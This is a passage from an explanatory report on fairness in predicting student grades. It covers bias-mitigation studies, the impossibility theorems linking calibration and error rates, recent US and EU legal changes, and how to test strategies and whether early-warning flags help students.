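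Some of the results suggest problems with the data or the code. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing. One method, which changes predictions specifically to achieve equalized odds, widened the average error-rate gap for logistic regression and the random forest. The data also gave each pupil at most one demographic label, such as "female" or "Asian" but never both. When Stinar and Bosch adjusted the inputs to hide group membership, some pupils labelled female ended up in the Asian group. The study shows the risk of applying standard tools to unsuitable data, but it provides little evidence about how well the methods work on complete student records.

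### Recent tests on grades and exams

Reweighting did much better in the closest recent test on grades. Lin and Stinar (2026), in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, predicted grades or passes in four small datasets and compared men with women. The gap in the table is the average difference between men and women in true and false positive rates.

| Data | Students | Gap, unweighted → reweighted | AUC, unweighted → reweighted |
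|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics course | 714 | 5 → 6 points | 0.63 → 0.70 |
| Portuguese language course | 649 | 10 → 1 points | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| Maths course | 395 | 27 → 4 points | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| End-of-term grades in higher education | 145 | 15 → 7 points | 0.77 → 0.60 |

In the language and maths courses, reweighting removed most of the gap without lowering AUC, possibly because Lin and Stinar removed other sensitive attributes but seem to have kept gender as an input. The weights could then act much like separate cut-offs for each gender. The MATHia model had no such input.

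The datasets are too small to provide strong evidence. In the smallest, only 15 women passed, so the prediction for each one can change the women's TPR by nearly 7 points. Lin and Stinar write that all four of their methods reduced bias in the maths data, but one of them, which adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome, increased the error-rate gap from 27 points to 32. In the Harvard data, the disparate impact remover raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.89. This result also needs checking, because the remover only makes the inputs less informative about gender, which should not make them so much more informative about grades.

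Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, used a method similar to group-size weighting. They predicted which of 215 Indiana high school students would score below 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam. About 88% of the students were White or Asian, so the researchers randomly duplicated the other students' records until the groups were balanced. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap in how often the models flagged each group as at risk grew significantly, and the error-rate gaps did not change significantly.

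Their description suggests that they duplicated records before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, copies of the same student's record could appear in both sets, and the models would look more accurate than they were. Only about 25 students were neither White nor Asian, so an ordinary test set of a quarter of the data would have had about six. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against balancing by race.

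*Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2026) reports that adversarial debiasing helped cut the gap between groups in how often students were predicted to do well from 15.3% to 4.2%. This result does not contradict the audit of knowledge tracing, because the study measured demographic parity, the criterion that this kind of adversary promotes. The researchers also used fairness constraints, so the adversary may account for only part of the reduction.

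All these studies adjust for one attribute at a time. Pham, Do and colleagues (2024), in *FAIREDU*, propose a method for several at once, such as race, gender and age. They use regression to predict every other input from the sensitive attributes, then subtract the predicted part:

new value = old value − (constant + sum of coefficient × sensitive attribute)

If the average prior GPA is 3.2 in one group and 2.9 in another, subtracting the group average gives a student with a 3.0 a value of −0.2 in the first group and +0.1 in the second. Pham and colleagues report better fairness than leading methods, with little loss of accuracy. However, subtraction removes only differences in averages, so a model might still detect a group from the spread of its grades. It also requires every student's race at prediction time, so in practice it has the same legal and ethical difficulties as using race as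 an input.

None of these studies reproduces Berkeley's ranking. Adversarial debiasing did not improve ABROCA in the large audit, and its one clear success was on demographic parity. The effect of reweighting ranged from none to closing most of a gap, depending on the model and the data.

| Study | Task | Strategy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Next answer or assessment result, by poverty and gender | Reweighting, adversary | ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015, except in one run that lost 13 points of AUC |
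| Stinar and colleagues | Next maths answer, by reading ability | Reweighting | Almost no change |
| *Inside the Black Box* | Degree completion, by race | Reweighting, adjusted inputs, constraints in training | Reweighting did little; one constraint method did most; gaps remained |
| McConvey and colleagues | Programme completion, by gender, age and residency | Six adjustments to finished predictions | Some gaps narrowed while many more students got wrong predictions |
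| Stinar and Bosch | Passing a school test, by demographic label | Reweighting, adjusted inputs, changed predictions | Fairness rose 22% on average; AUC fell to about chance or below |
| Lin and Stinar | Grades or passes, by gender | Reweighting, artificial examples, adjusted inputs | Reweighting closed most of the gap in two of four small datasets |
| Cheng and colleagues | Statistics exam, by race | Duplicating records from small groups | Higher accuracy, possibly inflated; wider gap in who was flagged |
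| Pham and colleagues | Several education datasets, by several attributes | Subtracting group averages from inputs | Reported better fairness with little loss of accuracy |
| *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques* | Student performance | Adversary with fairness constraints | Demographic parity gap fell from 15.3% to 4.2% |

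## Why accuracy and equal error rates pull apart

At Berkeley, the model with race as an input was the most accurate, but it also had the widest gaps in TPR and TNR. Such gaps can occur without poor training. When one group earns more As than another, even a model that makes perfect use of its inputs will usually have different error rates for the two groups, and equalizing those rates lowers accuracy.

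### A calibrated score with unequal errors

Take two new groups, X and Y, with 100 students each. The model gives every student a score of either 0.8 or 0.4 and predicts an A if the score is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 80% of students with a score of 0.8 earn an A, and 40% of students with a score of 0.4 do.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a score of 0.8 | 75 | 25 |
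| Of these, students who earn an A | 60 | 20 |
| Students with a score of 0.4 | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, students who earn an A | 10 | 30 |
| Base rate | 70% | 50% |
| TPR | 86% | 40% |
| TNR | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, so knowing a student's group would not improve the prediction. Yet the model underestimates 30 of the 50 students who earn an A in group Y (60%), compared with 10 of the 70 in group X (14%), because these students have the lower score. The errors differ in the same direction as at Berkeley, where the groups with fewer As generally had lower TPRs and higher TNRs.

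### The price of equal error rates

With a fixed set of scores, a university can raise a group's TPR only by predicting more As, which lowers its TNR. Jiang and Pardos call this an "intrinsic tension". If the university predicted an A for everyone in group Y, TPR would rise from 40% to 100%, but TNR would fall from 90% to zero.

How much accuracy falls depends on the scores of the students whose predictions change. If a student has a 40% chance of an A, changing the prediction to an A lowers the chance that it is correct from 60% to 40%, an average loss of 0.2 correct predictions. For a student with a 49% chance, the loss is only 0.02. Small adjustments therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when many students are close to the cut-off, but no students are close to it in this example.

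The groups' ROC curves show which combinations of TPR and TNR are possible. To reach the points between the cut-offs, the university has to use a lottery, for example by predicting an A for a random third of the students with a score of 0.4. This table gives the highest TPR that each group can reach at several TNRs:

| TNR | Group X's highest TPR | Group Y's highest TPR | Highest TPR open to both | Overall accuracy if both use it |
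|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 17% | 40% | 17% | 46% |
| 68% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so whichever curve is lower sets the limit. Hardt and colleagues showed that this holds for any score. Here the best possible accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. The university could reach 60% by predicting an A for every student. It could also choose the point where the curves cross, but it would then have to randomly pick about 27 students in group X who have an 80% chance of an A and predict that they won't get one.

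*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes such adjustments as leaving the worst-served group with performance no better, and often worse, than before. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the scores are already the best estimates that the inputs and group membership allow, no other method of satisfying equalized odds, including adversarial training, can beat adjusting those scores.

Other criteria reduce accuracy less in this example. The best rule with equal TPRs has an accuracy of 64%, and the best with demographic parity has 65%. But the ranking of the criteria can change with the data. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to work out how much of its maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules. The lender would keep 99.3% with a race-blind cut-off, 92.8% with equal TPRs, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

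The two-score example is extreme because its scores are such weak predictors of each student's outcome. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.05, with the same base rates, accuracy would be 95% without any constraint and about 92.5% with equalized odds, so the loss in accuracy would fall from 10 points to about 2.5.

### The impossibility results

In a 2016 paper on risk scores, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. For grade prediction, the conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that students who earn an A have the same average score in every group, and that students who don't earn an A also have the same average score in every group.

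The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of As. Let b be the group's base rate, y the average score of its A students and x the average score of the others. Then

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which, unless prediction is perfect, rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. In the two-score example, A students average 0.74 in group X and 0.56 in group Y, while the other students average 0.60 in group X and 0.44 in group Y.

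The result doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to an adviser who estimates students' chances by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

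For grades, the matching measure of reliability is precision, the share of predicted As that turn out to be right. Chouldechova's equation then becomes

1 − TNR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The equation follows from counting the correct predicted As, which are b × TPR of the group, and the wrong ones, which are (1 − b) × (1 − TNR). Precision determines the ratio between them. In the example, precision is 80% in both groups, so the right side is 2.33 × 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.50 for group X and 1 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 for group Y. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their TPRs and TNRs can't both match unless every predicted A is correct or the model identifies no A students.

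A university therefore has to let precision, TPR or TNR differ between groups. Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the best choice, and using a separate cut-off for each group can produce it. Lowering the cut-off for group Y would raise its TPR, but a predicted A would then be less reliable for students in group Y than for those in group X.

The two theorems relate to accuracy only indirectly, through the rule that maximizes it. That rule applies a single 50% cut-off to the best calibrated score available, and equalizing error rates usually means departing from it. The theorems don't prevent groups from having equal *accuracy*, though. A model with a TPR and TNR of 75% in every group would be 75% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates.

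The conflict also appears in student records. In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee et al. (2020) built a model from one university's administrative data and found gender and racial bias on two of three fairness measures. They then adjusted the model's predictions to show how the three measures trade off against one another.

### What each strategy gives up

The strategies compared at Berkeley and elsewhere pursue different goals, so each gives up something different:

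| Strategy | Pushes towards | Tends to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving race out | The same prediction for the same record | Calibration within groups, if race adds information |
| Race as an input | Calibration within groups and higher accuracy | Equal TPR and TNR |
| Group-size weights | A close fit for small groups | Accuracy for large groups, and stability |
| Graduation-rate weights | A close fit for groups that have graduated less often | Some accuracy for other groups |
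| Grade weights | A TPR and TNR closer to each other | Calibrated probabilities |
| Group-and-grade weights | Demographic parity | Calibration and some accuracy |
| Adversary given the hidden state | Demographic parity | Calibration and some accuracy |
| Adversary also given the true grade | Equalized odds | Calibration and some accuracy |

Only the last strategy directly targets equalized odds, and Jiang and Pardos didn't test it. The others narrow the gaps in TPR and TNR only as a side effect, so applying them more strongly won't necessarily bring a university closer to equalized odds.

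The conflict between accuracy and equal error rates is clearest when a model uses race as an input. When adding race corrects an overprediction of a group's grades, it improves calibration but also lowers that group's true positive rate.

### Errors that better data can remove

The limits above apply to a given set of inputs. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that a trade-off is inevitable if the most accurate model has unequal errors and nobody can raise accuracy for the worst-served group, because equalizing errors then requires worse predictions for the other groups. The study also cites cases in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

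Suppose many students in group Y transferred from other colleges, and the university obtains their earlier transcripts and learns that half of the students with a score of 0.4 have a 60% chance of an A and the other half a 20% chance. With the cut-off still at 50%, accuracy in group Y rises from 65% to 72.5%. TPR rises to 85%, almost the same as group X's 86%, and TNR falls to 60%, much closer to group X's 50%.

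With the new transcripts, the university can also achieve equalized odds with much less loss of accuracy. It can leave group X's predictions alone and adjust group Y's to match group X's error rates. Overall accuracy is then 71%, compared with 70% for the original model, which had very unequal error rates. Group Y's accuracy rises from 65% to 68%, but the model identifies only half of the group's struggling students, down from 90%. If the predictions decide who gets tutoring, the university might prefer to keep group Y's higher TNR and accept a gap in error rates between the groups.

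Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in equalized odds because it gives the institution a reason to collect better data on the worst-served group, even if that group is small. Under equalized odds, that group limits the performance of the whole system. If overall accuracy is the only goal, better data on a small group may not be worth the expense.

One sign of avoidable error is another model that raises both TPR and TNR for a group without lowering either rate for anyone else. If TPR rises while TNR falls, the new model may only have moved the cut-off. To check, an evaluator can set the old model's cut-off so that its TNR matches the new model's, then compare their TPRs. In the transfer example, the old model would reach a TPR of only 60% at a TNR of 60%, so the new model's gain to 85% comes from better information.

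### How large the conflict is in practice

Researchers disagree about how much making predictions fairer reduces their accuracy. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined pretrial release decisions in Broward County, Florida, and found that the trade-off can be large. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no trade-off in four other settings.

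One of the four was school dropout in El Salvador. The education ministry couldn't afford to help every student at risk, so the model listed the 10,000 at highest risk in the state of San Salvador. Before any adjustment, the share of future dropouts who made the list differed by as much as 250% between students who were old for their grade and other students. This share is the TNR if staying in school is the positive outcome. Rodolfa and colleagues gave the two groups separate cut-offs, chosen on earlier data to equalize the share while keeping the list the same length. Across all four settings, this substantially reduced the disparities on later data, and the share of correct names on the list changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

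This is good evidence that a program with a short list can often reach groups more equally with little loss of accuracy. The people who swap places are near the cut-off, so their risks are similar. But the study equalized only one error rate. The share of students wrongly put on the list could still differ between groups, so the results don't show that equalized odds can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. The El Salvador analysis also covered only a few time periods, which makes a small loss hard to rule out.

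Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object to the impossibility theorems themselves, because few institutions need exact equality. They worked out how many combinations of error rates remain possible if each measure may differ slightly between groups. For TPR, TNR and accuracy, the possible share of all combinations is

4t / d − 4t² / d²

where t is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. But this is the easier version of the problem, since equal accuracy is compatible with equal error rates anyway. For the harder version, with precision in place of accuracy, they counted combinations by computer. Many remained at the same tolerance when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially if both were near 50%.

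A combination of TPR, TNR and precision may be arithmetically possible but still unachievable by any real model. Berkeley's highest and lowest base rates were about 61% and 42%. If a model had a TPR and TNR of 75% in both groups, its precision would be 82% in the group with the higher base rate and 68% in the other. Letting TPR and TNR each differ between the groups by the full 5 points allowed would still leave a precision gap of about 9 points. Only a better model, or one that predicted far fewer As, could bring all three measures within 5 points.

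Bell and colleagues also tested real data, including Ukrainian school-leaving exams. For mathematics, the outcome they studied occurred for 40% of rural and 28% of urban students, and they found acceptable lists containing anywhere from 5% to 90% of students. For German, where the rates were 27% and 9%, they found none. However, their program chose each list using the students' true outcomes. The mathematics result therefore shows that acceptable lists exist, but a university would have to choose one before it knew the outcomes.

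The effect of a fairness intervention also depends on the size of the starting gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a standard tool for setting separate cut-offs for each group to models from eight evaluations, including one of 395 Portuguese mathematics pupils compared by sex. When the gap in positive predictions began above 20 points, the tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When it began below 5 points, the tool worsened the disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures among the large gaps reversed after Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on separate data. Some apparent drawbacks of fairness interventions may therefore come from small samples and overfitted cut-offs, which are avoidable.

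### When the recorded grade is wrong

All these calculations count a prediction as correct if it matches the record. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) shows why that matters. Its fairness-adjusted models seemed to lose a good deal of accuracy, especially for Black and Hispanic people. Drawing on follow-up data on whether each person reoffended within two years of release, the study argues that the usual comparison overstates this loss.

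Grades raise a similar problem. Stinar and Bosch write that student assessment has long been "plagued with biases" against some demographic groups, though they don't estimate how large these biases are. During the pandemic, the UK government cancelled school exams and proposed giving some students predicted grades instead. Jiang and Pardos note that the government withdrew the plan after the predictions proved inaccurate because of historical biases.

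Biased grading can reverse the apparent trade-off. In the original two-score example, suppose that one in five of group Y's lower grades should have been an A. Of the 75 students with a score of 0.4, 30 have a recorded A and 45 do not, but 9 of those 45 deserved one. Predicting an A for all 75 matches only 30 of their recorded grades, so it appears less accurate than predicting an A for none of them. But 39 of the students deserved an A and 36 did not, so predicting an A for all of them is more accurate.

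The bias also distorts the error rates. Group Y's recorded TPR is 40%, but if the undeserved grades are spread evenly across both scores, the model identifies only 35% of the students whose work deserved an A. A method that equalized TPR using the recorded grades would miss part of the harm.

Nobody can tell whether grades are biased from predictions, grades and race alone. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending scenarios in which the equivalent data have identical joint statistics. In one, the best predictor uses group membership directly. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines who repays and happens to differ between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second may not, but no test of those statistics can distinguish them. A university would need other evidence, such as marks from instructors who regrade the same work without seeing students' names.

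A biased grade may still be the right thing to predict for some purposes. If a scholarship depends on a student's recorded average, the student can lose it because of an unfairly low grade, and an adviser would want to know about that risk in advance. But admission to an advanced course should depend on whether the student can do the work, and using a model that accurately predicts biased grades would exclude capable students.

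## Choosing a strategy and checking that it worked

Before a university compares the strategies' error rates, it needs to settle what action a prediction will trigger, what it can legally do with data on students' race, and whether it can retrain the model. The answers often rule out most of the strategies.

### What the prediction triggers

TNR matters most when a university uses predictions to offer tutoring, and TPR matters most when it uses them to admit students to an advanced course or honours programme. A university that uses the same score for both can set two cut-offs. For example, it might offer tutoring to anyone with less than a 60% predicted chance of an A and admit anyone with more than a 40% chance to the advanced course. Students between the two cut-offs would get both, which costs money but avoids much of the conflict between the two rates.

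The cut-off usually matters more than the strategy. At Berkeley, no strategy moved any group's TPR or TNR by more than about 4 points, except for Pacific Islanders, who had very few grades. A modest change in the cut-off can easily move these rates further, so it makes sense to choose the cut-off first and compare strategies at that setting.

The budget often determines the cut-off for offering help. Suppose advisers can see 600 of 4,000 new students, and 1,000 of the 4,000 will fall short. Even a perfect list of 600 names would include only 60% of the students who need help, so TNR cannot exceed 60% under any fairness method unless advisers can see more students.

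The university also has to decide whether it wants a high TNR in every group or an equal TNR across groups. At Berkeley, the race-blind model had its lowest TNR for White students, so equalizing TNR would have shifted offers of tutoring towards them. A university that mainly wants to reach underrepresented students would do better to set a minimum TNR for each group than to aim for a small range across groups.

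### What the law allows

The strategies use race at different points:

| When the university uses race | Strategies |
|---|---|
| At prediction | Race as an input; subtracting group averages from the inputs; separate cut-offs for each group |
| In training only | Weights based on group; an adversary that predicts race |
| In auditing only | Race-blind model, with or without grade weights |

The main federal law in the United States is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in education programmes that receive federal money, so it applies to advising and course access as well as admissions. Federal regulations under Title VI used to cover both treating students differently because of their race and disparate impact, where a policy ignored race on paper but affected one group much more than another.

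The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education, which oversees schools and universities, did the same in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), a final rule in effect since July 24, 2026. In its announcement, the department argued that the old provisions had effectively required institutions to consider race to comply. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect a legal challenge and note that state civil rights laws still apply, in a law firm's briefing titled *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*. In November, The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that the two departments had also withdrawn older guidance, including advice to colleges on race-conscious admissions.

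These changes favour race-blind models. If such a model misses more struggling students in one group than in another, the Department of Education can no longer act on that difference alone. A model that gives two students with identical transcripts different predictions because of their race carries much more legal risk, since the department still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination. Using a different cut-off for each race carries the same risk.

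The legal status of strategies that use race only in training is less clear. The finished model makes the same prediction for students with identical records, whatever their race, but the university chose the training weights or the adversary with race in mind, and an opponent could argue that this was a racial purpose. Auditing is the safest use of race, because comparing a model's errors by race changes nobody's prediction. The new rule removes a liability and does not stop a university from checking its own model.

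The European Union's AI Act regulates the system itself and places heavier duties, such as documentation and human oversight, on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a person can reach. It probably covers a predictor that controls entry to an advanced course. Whether it covers one that only prompts an adviser to call a student is less clear. A developer who decides to treat a listed system as lower risk must document that decision.

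Those duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028. A grade predictor would normally be a stand-alone system.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that the same amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and widened the legal basis for using sensitive data. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could use data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that developers and users of other systems may now do so too, if the processing is strictly necessary and they have suitable safeguards. An audit by ethnic group fits this purpose well, and using group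 weights or an adversary plausibly counts as correcting bias. Adding ethnicity as an ordinary input to improve accuracy does not fit the purpose, so a European university would need another legal basis for it.

### When the university cannot retrain the model

Reweighting, adversarial debiasing and adding inputs all require retraining the model. Many colleges can't do that because they buy their early-warning system under a contract that lets them see the scores but not change the model. McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can do in that position. They built a replica of an Ontario college's system from its 168,550 student records, then treated it as a model they could not change. They used half of the records to train the replica, a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up six adjustments, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. The replica's errors may differ from the real system's,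 so the pattern of results matters more than the exact figures.

The table shows how many of the 42,138 predictions each adjustment changed when it was meant to improve fairness by age, gender or residency (domestic or international).

| Adjustment | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cut-off, tuned for fairness | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
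| Relabelling of borderline students | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Counterfactual correction | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Equal share of good predictions | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

Three of the six methods changed no predictions for at least one attribute. A college could buy or build a tool that uses one of them, announce that it had dealt with bias, and still send advisers the same list as before. At the other extreme, the equal-share method changed about a third of the predictions. McConvey and colleagues had also selected a seventh method, but it could handle only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing.

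Two adjustments widened the gap between domestic and international students. Relabelling takes students with a 40% to 60% chance of finishing their programme and predicts success for those in the disadvantaged group and failure for the rest. Counterfactual correction estimates how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaces the predictions that seem most biased. These versions of both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. That was international students, with 17,738 test records against 24,400 for domestic students, but the model already predicted success for far more of them.

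| | Predicted to finish, domestic | Predicted to finish, international | TNR, domestic | TNR, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 75.6% | 91.6% | 56.2% | 43.7% |
| Relabelling, smaller group favoured | 71.3% | 92.1% | 61.6% | 41.8% |
| Counterfactual correction | 75.6% | 95.6% | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| Relabelling, domestic students favoured | 79.4% | 88.1% | 50.1% | 53.8% |

The gap in good predictions grew from 16 points to about 21 with relabelling and 20 with counterfactual correction. All 706 corrected predictions were for international students. The reported rates imply that about four in five of those students did not finish, so the correction removed mostly justified warnings. McConvey and colleagues got the same 706 changes with each of 20 random seeds, which shows that the result is stable but doesn't test the assumptions behind the correction.

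When they set the relabelling method to favour domestic students instead, the gap shrank to about 9 points. By the same calculation, the college would miss roughly 510 more struggling domestic students and 280 fewer international ones. Counterfactual correction with the same setting changed nothing.

Which group is disadvantaged depends on how the college uses the prediction, so neither rule for naming that group is enough on its own. International students receive more good predictions, which helps them if the college is awarding opportunities. But the unadjusted model also misses 56% of the international students who will not finish, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. If the college is offering help, the model serves international students worse, and giving them even more good predictions harms them.

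Most of these adjustments treat students differently by group, so a US university that applied them to race would face the legal problem described above. The main exception is a single cut-off for everyone. A university buying a system has more influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require information on the training data, regular audits and a right to retraining when the student body changes. They also warn that audit rights often achieve little, because vendors cooperate poorly and few colleges have the expertise to use them.

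### Testing on a later cohort

The test should use students who entered after everyone in the training data, as the Berkeley test did. McConvey and colleagues instead divided their records at random, which was good enough for comparing adjustments but not for judging how well a model will perform on next year's students.

Before anyone looks at the test results, the university should write down the grade that counts as good, the cut-off, the comparison it cares about most and the smallest improvement worth having. It can choose these using a separate validation set. This matters because four strategies, seven racial groups and two error rates make 56 comparisons with the baseline, and about three of them would look statistically significant by chance even if no strategy had any effect.

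The test report should give counts as well as percentages for every group: how many students earned the good grade, how many of those the model identified, and the same two counts for students who fell short. Readers can then see when a rate is based on only 62 grades, as it was for Pacific Islander students at Berkeley.

Strategies should face each other in pairs, on the same students. Suppose that 400 students in one group fall short of an A. The current model identifies 300 of them and a new one identifies 312, so TNR rises from 75% to 78%. As with the Berkeley counts, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the two disagree:

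| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Current model wrong | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The 348 students on whom both models are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Among the other 52, the new model wins 32 to 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in eight. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement and n for the number of students, the 95% margin of error on the change in TNR is

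1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true change could lie anywhere from −0.5 to +6.5 points. If the models had disagreed on only 16 students, with the new model right on 14 and the old one right on 2, TNR would still have risen from 75% to 78%, but the margin would have been 1.9 points and chance would be a poor explanation for the rise. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two rates as coming from different students would give a margin of nearly 6 points in both cases.

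This formula assumes one grade per student. When students take several courses, each student's grades are correlated, so the university should use bootstrapping instead. Each round resamples students, keeping all of a student's grades together, and records the difference between the two models' TNRs. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. To test whether a gap between two groups has narrowed, the analyst records the change in the gap in each round. Naming the two groups in advance is better than using the range or ABROCA, because chance inflates both.

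Resampling does not capture the variation between training runs, so the university also has to train each strategy several times with different random seeds and repeat the comparison. If the new model is 3 points better with one seed and 2 points worse with the next, the results do not justify adopting the strategy. McConvey and colleagues used 5,000 resamples but held each method's settings fixed, so their intervals do not include this variation.

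The university should repeat this check every year, because grading standards and intakes change. Successful tutoring will also distort the results. If the model flags a student who then earns an A because of tutoring, the prediction will look wrong, so the group that benefits most from tutoring could appear to have the highest false alarm rate. To interpret the figures, the university needs to record which students were offered tutoring and which took it up.

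### How other design choices move the results

A fair comparison of two strategies keeps all other modeling choices the same, but those choices may affect the results more than the strategy does. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues trained 6,912 models, one for every combination of 11 choices. These included whether to give the model race and sex, how to handle missing values, which algorithm to use and whether to balance the training data. The models predicted whether first-year students at a US research university would return the next autumn. About 98% of the students returned.

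Undersampling balances the two outcomes by discarding most of the returning students. It lowered AUC by about 0.20 to 0.25 in most versions. It also narrowed the equalized-odds gap between racial groups by 30 to 60 points, which Tang and colleagues attribute to poor predictions for every race. Anyone who looked only at that gap would have chosen undersampling despite the lower AUC. Undersampling also widened the gap between men and women.

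Adding race made no visible difference to AUC. Leaving it out lowered the racial gap by about 10 points in some versions and hardly at all in others. Tang and colleagues conclude that exclusion was narrowly the better choice for this university. However, they sorted the results with and without race separately, then compared the two curves. Matching each model with the one that differed only in the use of race, as in the paired example above, would give stronger evidence. So few students left that some racial groups must have had very few leavers in the test data, which makes their error rates unstable.

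Even models with nearly equal accuracy can flag different students. In Education Next (2021), Bird, Castleman and colleagues reported on six models that predicted graduation for 331,254 Virginia community college students. AUC ranged from 0.88 for linear regression to 0.90 for XGBoost, and leaving out demographic inputs barely changed accuracy. But XGBoost gave a high-risk rating to only 60% of the students whom linear regression rated high-risk. If a college can help only a limited number of students, its choice of algorithm may determine which students get help. Error rates by group won't show this, so a comparison of strategies should also report how many of the same students they flag.

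The Ontario replica's designers balanced its training data, which made the model overestimate the risk of not finishing, and then calibrated the scores to correct this. Calibration alone cut the true negative rate for international students from 59% to 44%. Only two of the six fairness adjustments changed that rate by as much.

### Whether flags help students

Equal error rates matter little if the predictions don't lead to anything useful. The largest study of whether they do, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), examined nearly a decade of records from Wisconsin's early-warning system, which gave every pupil in the middle grades a risk score for failing to finish high school on time. The scores were informative. Almost 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high risk.

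The researchers measured the label's effect by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils are nearly alike, so any difference in graduation should come from the label and whatever the school did in response. Being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all.

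One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the Wisconsin system ran from 2012 to 2023 without prescriptive guidance on how to act on them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The high-risk label may also have harmed students. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), students described it as stigmatizing and discouraging.

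Perdomo and colleagues also describe two randomized trials of early-warning systems in other schools. In the larger one, about half of 73 schools adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The best result for a university comes from a trial at Georgia State with 1,037 students who entered in 2016, described in *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). Half had ordinary advising, and the other half had specially trained advisers who used risk alerts, regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and stepped in early. After four years, the second group's GPA was 0.16 points higher and its students had earned 6 more credits on average. After six years, its graduation rate was 7% higher.

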